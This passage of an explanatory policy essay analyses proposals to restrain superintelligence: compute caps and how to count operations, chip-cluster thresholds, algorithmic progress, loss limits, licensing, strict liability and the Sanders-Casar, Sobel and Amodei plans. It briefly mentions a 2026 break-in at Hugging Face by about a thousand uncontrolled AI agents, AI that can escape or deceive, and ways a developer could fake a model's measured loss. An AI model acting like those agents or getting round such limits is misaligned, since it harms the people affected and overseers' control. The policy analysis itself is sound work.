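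Governments could also narrow the gap by paying for better tools. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings instead of a race to AGI. The programme would develop mathematical proofs that an AI system has a working off switch, rewrite existing software so that it is verifiably secure, and invest in AI for science. LawZero started with $40 million, while the leading companies spend many billions of dollars a year on systems that they increasingly train to act. Agents do better in the tests partly because of that spending, and nobody has yet trained a Scientist AI on a scale that would allow a fair comparison.

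## Limiting the computing power used for AI

Most of the plans limit compute, because both tools and agents need enormous numbers of chips to match the leading systems of 2026. Anyone can copy a program for almost nothing and send it abroad in seconds, but chips must be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled. Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares compute on this scale to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

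Very few companies can produce the hardware for advanced AI. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the advanced processors inside them, according to Scher and colleagues. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for the chips' fast memory. A government can therefore start counting the chips from the records of a few sellers.

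*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that testing finished models for dangerous abilities misses the dangers nobody has thought of. A limit on compute avoids that problem, but only if compute is a fair guide to danger. Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the compute used in training by counting about six operations per token (a word or part of one) for every weight the model uses. Two of these operations run the text through the network, and four work out how to adjust the weights. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. Running a model takes only the first two operations per weight,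 so DeepSeek-V3 needs about 74 billion operations to write one token.

A law needs more detail than this. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, for example, so a developer could make a run look smaller by changing the number format. Scher and colleagues would count the operations both as performed and as converted to a standard 16-bit format, then use the higher total.

A harder problem is deciding which operations belong to a model. *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* set out a method that starts from a single answer given by an AI:

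1. List every computation that could have changed the answer. This includes the model's work on the answer, its training, and the preparation of its training data.
2. If another AI's output went into any of these, add the computations behind that AI too.
3. Stop tracing back wherever a person made a significant change to the material.
4. Add up the operations.

Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then uses that model's answers to train a small one with 2 × 10^24. The usual count for the small model is 2 × 10^24. Aguirre's count also includes the large model's training, for a total of 3.02 × 10^26, because the small model got much of its skill from the large one.

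The total computation that Aguirre would cap also grows while an agent works, because an agent that keeps notes builds each step on all its earlier ones. At the top speed he would allow, 10^20 operations a second, the agent would reach his cap of 10^27 operations within 116 days. On a strict reading of his proposal, it would then have to stop until a person had substantially reworked its notes.

The method leaves out some computation. If a person picks the best of 50 trained models, the operations spent on the other 49 don't count. The method can also be impossible to apply in full, because the web contains so much text written by chatbots. A strict count would add the training of every chatbot whose text turned up in the data. A regulator would probably have to count only the outputs that a developer had deliberately collected.

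### Where the plans set their limits

| Operations in training | What happens above this level | Examples above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI treaty: inspectors must approve and monitor the run | GPT-3 (2020), about 3 × 10^23 |
| 10^24 | MIRI treaty: illegal | DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10^24; the protein model ESM3, narrowly |
| 10^25 | Aguirre: developers register the run. Sanders-Casar bill: temporary pause. EU law: extra safety duties | GPT-4 (2023), about 2 × 10^25; Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024), about 4 × 10^25 |
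| 10^26 | US executive order of 2023, since rescinded: developers report the run | xAI's Grok 4 (2025), about 5 × 10^26 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre: illegal until countries agree to raise the cap | None in early 2025; perhaps the largest models of 2026 |

The numbers for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates, because their developers don't publish totals.

The MIRI limit is by far the strictest. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above 10^24 operations. People could keep using them, but nobody could train another or put more than 10^23 operations into retraining an old one. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a number below the state of the art to leave a margin for better methods. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of existing large warships.

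Aguirre set his cap above every model that existed when he wrote, but it might now forbid the largest ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If any developer kept up that pace after Grok 4, its largest training run passed the cap of 10^27 around the end of 2025.

His cap on running AI is much looser. It allows 10^20 operations a second, the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. An agent whose model uses 100 billion weights and writes 100 tokens a second needs 2 × 10^13 operations a second, so the cap leaves room for five million such agents in one connected system. Even if each needed ten times as much compute to reread its notes, there would be room for half a million. The group that broke into Hugging Face had little more than a thousand agents. Aguirre admits that a compute limit is a blunt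 instrument and probably won't prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low. He wants it mainly as a barrier against runaway superintelligence.

As Aguirre describes it, *A Narrow Path* proposes outright prohibitions instead of gradually tightening restrictions, and would send all frontier development through one international body. The definition of frontier development therefore determines which existing models a private company could no longer build by itself.

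### How many chips a limit allows

Inspectors can't see operations, but they can see chips. To connect the two, divide the operations by the speed of the cluster:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, 16 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second would together do 6.4 × 10^15 a second. They would take 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days, to do 10^22 operations, and about five years to do 10^24.

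| Chips | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

The MIRI treaty would require owners to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues assume faster computation than the table does. With lower-precision arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed, and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. An owner could therefore do a training run that needs approval without registering the chips, but a prohibited run would take over two years.

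The smallest cluster that governments need to register depends on how long a violator would be willing to wait. Under the slower assumptions, reaching 10^24 operations would require about 320 chips running for three months, or 80 running for a year. A limit of 16 chips is well below both numbers, which leaves a margin for better methods, but small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect that locating 10,000 chips in one place would be fairly easy, and that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

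Aguirre's much higher cap allows a much higher threshold for cluster size. He would require special permission for clusters that can do 10^18 operations a second, about a thousand H100s. Such a cluster would take most of a century to reach 10^27 operations, so universities and small firms could own hundreds of chips without approval.

A cheat could also spread a training run over many small sites. Twenty groups of 16 chips could reach 10^24 operations in about three months if they worked together efficiently. The treaty therefore treats chips as one cluster if their owners network them to share a job, even if the chips are at different sites. The company Prime Intellect trained a model this way in 2024, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The model had 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, which is above the level at which the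 treaty requires approval.

### What better methods do to a fixed cap

A compute cap limits the number of operations in a training run, but better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute. Because of this algorithmic progress, a run that stays within the cap produces a better model each year.

Most estimates put the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at around threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three similar estimates, in which the compute needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months and so falls to between a quarter and a third after a year. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a wider range, from twofold to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for individual models that matched an earlier one with less compute, and found a median improvement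 of about tenfold a year. The cases ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

The estimate of slowest progress here comes from experiments. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year.

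The table shows how capable a model could be under a cap fixed at 10^24 operations, measured by the number of operations needed to reach the same capability today. The last column gives the time until a legal training run could match a model like Grok 4, which took 5 × 10^26 operations. Under Aguirre's cap, the figures in the middle columns would be a thousand times larger.

| Progress per year | Permitted after 3 years | Permitted after 10 years | Time to match 5 × 10^26 |
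|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 7 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^26 | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^28 | 6 years |
| 6-fold | 2.2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^31 | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold | 10^27 | 10^34 | 2.7 years |

If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year, which is a middle estimate, the strictest proposed cap would allow a model better than GPT-4 after three years and one far beyond any existing model after ten. Sixteen unregistered chips would need five years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations today, but after three years they could train an equally good model in 67 days. At any of these rates, a fixed cap would fail well before the end of the 20 years that ControlAI wants.

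The ten-year column is a calculation, not a forecast, since nobody knows whether such gains can continue that long. The gains also arrive unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, which is the design behind today's chatbots.

The same paper gives some reason to prefer a low cap. Many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique saves only a tenth at 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade for large models, but perhaps only 20-fold at 10^16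 operations. A low cap could therefore stay effective longer than the usual estimates imply. But those estimates describe a period when the leading companies competed to build the largest model. Aguirre expects a cap to make them compete over smaller models instead, so small-scale methods might start improving faster than they ever have.

### Cheaper chips

Falling computing prices are separate from improvements in training methods, though people often confuse the two. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s, which would cost $1.4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Aguirre cites a study in which the price of a given amount of computing performance fell by about 30% a year. After ten years at that rate, the same run would cost $39,000 and produce the same model. If prices instead stayed constant but methods improved threefold a year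 over the same ten years, a developer could train an equally good model for $24, or a much better one for $1.4 million.

So far, cheaper chips have not made the leading models cheaper to train. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that developers have increased the amount of compute they use faster than its price has fallen. A cap would end that growth, so each further drop in price would let more people afford the largest legal training run. More efficient chips also need less space and electricity, which makes a cluster easier to hide. This is why Scher and colleagues would ban research into better AI chips as well as better training methods.

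### Reasoning and copying

A model can also improve without a larger training run if it uses more compute to answer each question. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7% of the visual puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI at one setting, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The model's weights were the same both times, so a cap on training compute would not have prevented the improvement.

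Reasoning models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at prediction but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the stages after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

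Aguirre and the MIRI group both count reinforcement learning toward their caps on operations, but it seems to give a lot of capability per operation. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that developers could turn their existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. The treaty's limit of 10^23 operations on retraining old models is meant for cases like this.

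The treaty does not cap the computing power used to run AI. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. That was reasonable then, but it is much harder to defend now that METR attributes most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. A treaty signed in 2027 would leave the models behind that speedup in service.

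Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, takes even less computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took an open model with 32 billion weights and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger reasoning model R1. The small model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on the same small model instead, it solved 47%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the extra training took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations. Under the MIRI treaty, anyone could do this much training without telling an inspector.

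Aguirre's accounting covers distillation, since the small model's total includes the large one's. But R1's total was a few times 10^24, so a model distilled from it would still be hundreds of times below his cap. MIRI's limit is strict enough to cover that total, but it counts only the new training run. Combining Aguirre's accounting with a limit closer to MIRI's would work better than either proposal alone.

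### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published figures that bear on how quickly a cap might become less effective. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

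Multiplying the rates in the table by seven would be a mistake, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and a cap would have prevented that part of the improvement. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the line is steep because OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a lot of spare compute almost at once. If so, the steepness is partly due to OpenAI catching up, and the line should flatten. The loss figures alone are not enough to determine how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

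AI now does much of the research, which is another reason to expect the cap to lose its effect faster. If methods that improved threefold a year began to improve twice as fast, they would improve ninefold a year, close to the rate in the bottom row of the table. The cap of 10^24 would then hold back a model like Grok 4 for less than three years.

### Lowering the cap

The simplest response is to lower the cap as methods improve. Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could lower the cap, or raise it if developers proved their systems safe. Under the MIRI treaty, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission change its threshold without a full vote of Parliament.

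If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 operations would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years and 1.7 × 10^19 after ten to remain equally strict. A single H100 chip could complete a training run of 1.7 × 10^19 operations in 12 hours, and a good gaming computer could do it in a few days. No government could enforce such a limit without monitoring ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues accept this, and say that any tolerable system of checks would last only a few years if methods kept improving at the usual rate.

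Aguirre's cap has more room to fall, but only because it starts by allowing models a thousand times larger, some of which might already be too dangerous. After ten years it would be at 1.7 × 10^22 operations, which would still take 16 chips a month to perform.

### Restricting research

The MIRI group would therefore slow the improvement by banning research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. They would also ban research into different ways of building AI, because one might need so little compute that no cap could prevent its use.

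Without such a ban, a cap can create risks for later, because developers would continue to find better methods that they were not allowed to use at full scale. Larsen and colleagues warn that somebody could leak or steal these methods, or that a company could use them all at once if it broke the rules or the cap ended. They still think a cap is worth having, because the extra time is a gain unless the later jump in capability does more harm than the delay did good.

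Scher and colleagues think a research ban is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Two later findings make a ban look harder. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that most of the gain in small models came from data, and collecting and cleaning text is far more ordinary work than designing a neural network. The draft treaty covers this data work, but inspectors would have trouble telling a forbidden improvement from routine work. The number of skilled people also matters less when AI agents can run the experiments.

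### Measuring capability as well

Al Ramiah and colleagues would use tests to set the cap, although they reject tests as the main trigger. Suppose models trained with 10^24 operations typically score 60% on a broad set of tests, and a year later somebody reaches 60% with 2.5 × 10^23. The same score now takes a quarter of the compute, so the regulator divides the cap by four, with a margin for error. The tests don't have to detect any particular danger, but they must cover the best methods in use, and a company that had found a much better one would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

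Pachocki proposes a more direct limit, under which developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor them well enough. Better training methods lower loss just as larger training runs do, so they wouldn't weaken this limit the way they weaken a compute cap. Developers can also forecast a model's loss before training it, unlike most of its abilities.

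But loss covers only pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it, including that it ignores reinforcement learning. Companies would have an incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also fake a model's loss. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite measured loss because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

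It makes sense to limit both training compute and loss, because a compute cap misses gains from better methods and a loss limit misses gains from reinforcement learning. Neither covers what a finished model can do with more time to think. To cover that, a regulator would need to cap the computing power used to run AI far below Aguirre's 10^20 operations per second, or test each model at the highest setting its users could afford.

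## Writing the prohibition into national law

A limit on compute or loss restrains a company only if breaking it has legal consequences. A government can ban superintelligence outright, require a licence for advanced AI, pause development until rules exist, or impose strict liability, which makes a developer pay for any harm its AI causes even if the developer was careful. Most of the plans combine these measures. The measures differ mainly in who has to prove what and when.

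### Who has to prove what

If a company planned to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations, prosecutors enforcing a criminal ban would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model was superintelligent or that the company was working towards superintelligence. No accepted test exists for either, and the defence could easily find experts who disagreed with the prosecution's.

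Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the company, which may not go ahead unless it persuades a regulator that the model will be safe. A pause on training above 10^25 operations requires less judgement, because an inspector can calculate the total from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Under strict liability, nobody has to prove anything until the model harms someone.

| Instrument | What has to be proved | By whom | When |
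|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | The system or the work belongs to the prohibited class | The prosecutor | Usually after work has begun |
| Licence | The system is safe enough | The developer | Before training or release |
| Pause | The project is above a threshold | The regulator or prosecutor | As soon as work begins |
| Strict liability | The AI caused the harm | The victim | After the harm |

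Since 1938, the year after a drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people, the United States has required drug makers to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. Such a rule works because doctors can run trials that measure agreed outcomes, such as deaths. Nobody has a comparable trial for a general-purpose AI agent. A strict AI regulator might therefore refuse every application, which would amount to a ban, while a lenient one would rely on the companies' own tests.

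### Licences in *A Narrow Path*

Phase 0 of ControlAI's plan adds three kinds of licence to its outright bans on AI that can escape or improve other AI. To get a training licence, a developer must register the run in advance, predict what the model will be able to do, and explain how to shut it down. Operators of large data centres need a compute licence. An application licence covers new uses that extend an approved model's abilities, such as connecting it to tools.

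A developer that wants to sell an accounting agent might predict that the model will be good at arithmetic and poor at hacking, and get permission to train it. If the finished model is excellent at hacking, the regulator learns that the developer doesn't understand its own model. Even if the regulator didn't anticipate the danger itself, it can then refuse the application licence that would let the model use a bank's software.

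This is a sensible way to use a forecast, but Miotti himself complains that developers can't forecast abilities well, so an honest company might fail repeatedly. A shrewd company would avoid surprises by predicting every ability it could think of, and the regulator would therefore have to penalise vague forecasts as well as wrong ones.

The regulator would also need staff who could challenge the company's engineers, and those people can earn far more at the company. American aviation regulators let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

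Congress is already considering a weaker form of the licence. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal evaluation programme before they deploy a system, but not to achieve any particular result. The text on congress.wiki gives the energy secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and nationalisation is among the options the programme would study. A company might simply pay the fine for deploying without taking part, which starts at $1 million a day. That is $365 million a year, or about 3% of the $13 billion that OpenAI reportedly took in during 2025.

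### Making developers pay for harm

In most countries, somebody injured by another person's activity has to show that the other person was careless. Courts make exceptions for activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however much care people take. *Keep the Future Human* would extend these exceptions to AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole loss from any of the companies responsible. If an agent did $3 billion of damage and the start-up that deployed it had $10 million, the victims could collect the rest from the developer.

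Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the worst cases would be crimes. Legislation would also specify when a court could order a company to stop developing a high-risk system that had not yet harmed anyone.

Aguirre wants companies to have a way out of strict liability, because this gives them a reason to build tools. A developer would face only the ordinary rules if its AI met at least one of these conditions:

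- **Small:** it stays below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than Aguirre's caps, so at most 10^26 operations in training.
- **Weak:** it performs below the level of human experts at its intended tasks.
- **Narrow:** it has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.
- **Passive:** it can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
- **Demonstrably safe:** the developer has a mathematical proof, or a risk analysis that puts the expected harm at a negligible level.

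A developer claiming the compute exemption only has to supply credible estimates. For the other exemptions, the developer prepares a safety case, and an agency or accredited auditor decides whether to accept it. A protein-structure predictor would qualify as narrow, even though it far outperforms human experts. A chatbot would have trouble qualifying as passive if a customer could turn it into an agent in a few hours. The compute exemption is the easiest to abuse, because better training methods will steadily increase what a model below the threshold can do.

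This scheme has a considerable advantage over a ban because it can take effect without agreement on whether a system is superintelligent. But it deters companies only from harms they could afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year. The company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected bill is only $100 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap. So would a proposal in law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident suggests a much larger one could have happened.

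The Hugging Face break-in would be a good test of Weil's idea. Under Aguirre's rules, OpenAI would have owed compensation whether or not it had been careless. But the agents took only a limited amount of data, so the compensation might have been trivial for a company of that size. Punitive damages based on what a thousand uncontrolled agents could have done would be a much stronger deterrent, though a judge would have to estimate that potential harm.

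Existing law covers part of this. According to Out-Law, a British legal taskforce found that businesses in England and Wales can be liable for AI harms they never intended, in some cases regardless of fault. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. Victims must still show that the product was defective, which Aguirre's scheme would not require.

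### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar combine a ban, a pause and a licence. The text they introduced seems to define superintelligence more narrowly than their earlier summary did. According to Stan, a system must now outperform people in most domains or tasks, not just match them across a broad range.

That answers one objection to the bill, but Reason raises a more serious one. The bill also outlaws any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack, deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, and modify the system's own functions. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that current models can hack into computers and automate research. By their account, the leading models would be illegal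 as soon as the bill took effect.

The prohibition covers possessing, funding, developing and deploying such systems, even inside a company. A developer could obey the pause by stopping new work, but to obey the rule on possession it would have to delete models it already had or remove the forbidden traits. So would a hobbyist who had downloaded a model that was good at hacking. Sanders and Casar expect the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But nobody can reliably remove a skill from a model's weights, and researchers have often recovered abilities that developers had tried to train out. Congress could solve much of this problem by giving owners of existing models a deadline to register them and restrict access.

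The criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. In American law, a person is reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Hardly anyone sets out to lose control of an AI, so that standard makes sense for an executive who overrules the company's own testers. But every developer knows that large training runs sometimes produce unexpected abilities, so a prosecutor could describe almost any large run as reckless. A developer that followed a plan the regulator had approved should have a defence.

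Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Twenty years is the maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear programme, but anyone who builds an atomic weapon without authorisation faces at least 25 years.

Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would dissolve them. Prosecutors have been wary of destroying large firms since 2002, when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed around the time of its conviction for obstructing justice. The firm had employed about 85,000 people, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Dissolving an AI company would raise another problem because its most valuable asset might be the illegal model. Liquidators normally sell a company's assets to pay creditors, so the new agency would have to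 take control of the model's weights first.

### Ending the American pause

The pause on training above 10^25 operations would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call.

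Making the end of a pause depend on staffing is risky. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau's opponents delayed Senate confirmation of a director until July 2013. If the AI department faced a similar delay, the pause would continue for years without a vote to extend it. The incentives would differ from those in 2010, since the industry would want the department to open quickly. But it would also want a quick and easy set of rules, and requiring the rules to be "clear" does not make them strict.

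Sanders had already proposed another kind of pause. His bill of 25 March 2026, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would halt construction until Congress enacted legislation to protect the public from AI. A building site is even easier to inspect than a training run, but the moratorium would not affect existing data centres, and it would block new ones that would never be used for training.

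The superintelligence bill has very little chance of passing in this Congress. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Even some who share the sponsors' concerns have not backed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

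Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. In November, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. Such a bill would avoid the fight over a new department, but it would still need to define "recursive self-improvement". The current bill uses the phrase only once and doesn't define it.

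Other members of Congress have proposed a much milder bill. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would have the government's standards institute publish guidelines on deploying agents safely. Common Dreams points out that companies would be free to ignore them. Casar objects to leaving such decisions to companies' tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry".

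### The British bill

Under Sobel's bill, offenders could face large fines or imprisonment, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. This draws attention to a proposal, but bills introduced this way almost never become law without government support. On a small number of Fridays each session, they queue behind the bills of MPs who won a ballot for debating time. If MPs haven't reached a bill by 2.30 in the afternoon, a single member can block it by calling out "object". Parliament set the second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November 2026.

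The campaign therefore concentrated on Andy Burnham, the prime minister. Stan reports that the 70 parliamentarians who wrote to him on 11 September included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others. The group was unusually broad, although it made up only about 5% of the members of the two Houses. They asked Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach.

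By the end of November Burnham had moved towards the second request. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office on 30 November, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he plans to use the G20 presidency to seek that agreement. But *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that he indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. Sobel's supporters wanted a national ban to help bring about an international one, so putting the international principles first leaves their bill without a sponsor in government.

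### Slowing down without a ban

Amodei set out a different approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that requires frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The law would let the government block risky training and would require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

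The wait would slow a runaway loop of self-improvement far more than ordinary progress. If a new generation of models takes 180 days, adding 60 to 90 days cuts the pace to between 67% and 75% of what it would otherwise be. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would cut the pace to between 25% and 33%. However good the models became at research, no developer could go through more than about four to six generations a year.

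This is a clever feature, but it depends on the words "much stronger". A developer could release a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and never trigger the wait. To prevent this, the rule would have to compare each model with the last one that had gone through a full waiting period. Six generations a year might also be too many if people can't check each one properly in two months.

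Critics have attacked the plan from opposite sides. AI safety experts told Common Dreams that it would still allow dangerous progress, and Casar insisted on banning AI "too powerful for humans to control" (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often by making compliance too expensive for new competitors.

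Sacks has a point about the evaluators and risk assessments, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small one. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would be hardest on a company whose models already speed up its research a great deal, and METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic is one.

The safety critics have the better argument if nobody could control a superintelligence. Amodei's plan would let developers keep working towards one as long as each step passed inspection, and much would depend on whether the government had to prove that a training run was dangerous or the company had to prove that it was safe. His company's record on promises is also a reason to want firm rules. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause or delay new models if they outpaced its safeguards. The company dropped its unilateral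 commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

### What a ban would cost

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies, called the American bill "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He considers many of the worst risks speculative and wants safety research to proceed alongside development. He also thinks a ban would give China the lead, an objection that an international agreement would have to address.

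Castro's economic argument is stronger against the bill's pause and its ban on precursor traits than against its ban on superintelligence. Banning superintelligence would give up benefits that nobody has yet and nobody can estimate with any confidence. The pause would stop new models at about the scale of GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and the ban on precursor traits could take away models that people already use at work.

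Two older forecasts give a rough idea of the cost. In 2023 Goldman Sachs predicted that AI like ChatGPT could raise global output by 7% over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the productivity gain at no more than 0.66% over the same period. If the gains arrived evenly and a pause delayed them all by two years, the American economy would be 0.13% to 1.4% smaller until it caught up. In an economy of about $30 trillion a year, that is roughly $40 billion to $420 billion a year.

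AI has improved a great deal since both forecasts were made, so the true cost might be higher. But the calculation assumes that businesses would stop getting better at using the models they already had. If Congress changed the rule on possession but let businesses keep using those models, much of the gain would still occur.

Investors would also lose money, and some might sue for compensation, though they would not necessarily win. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose property had lost most of its value when the state prohibited alcohol.

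The disagreement over speculative risks is largely about the burden of proof. Castro wants evidence of danger before the government gives up the benefits of advanced AI, while Sanders wants evidence that the technology can be controlled before companies develop it further. He told reporters that it is irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced "if the leaders acknowledge they are losing control." The break-ins of 2026 support his case for restricting today's agents, but they don't show that a permanent ban is better than a strict licence. If researchers learned to control superintelligence, a licence would let people benefit from it, while the American ban would remain in force until Congress repealed it.

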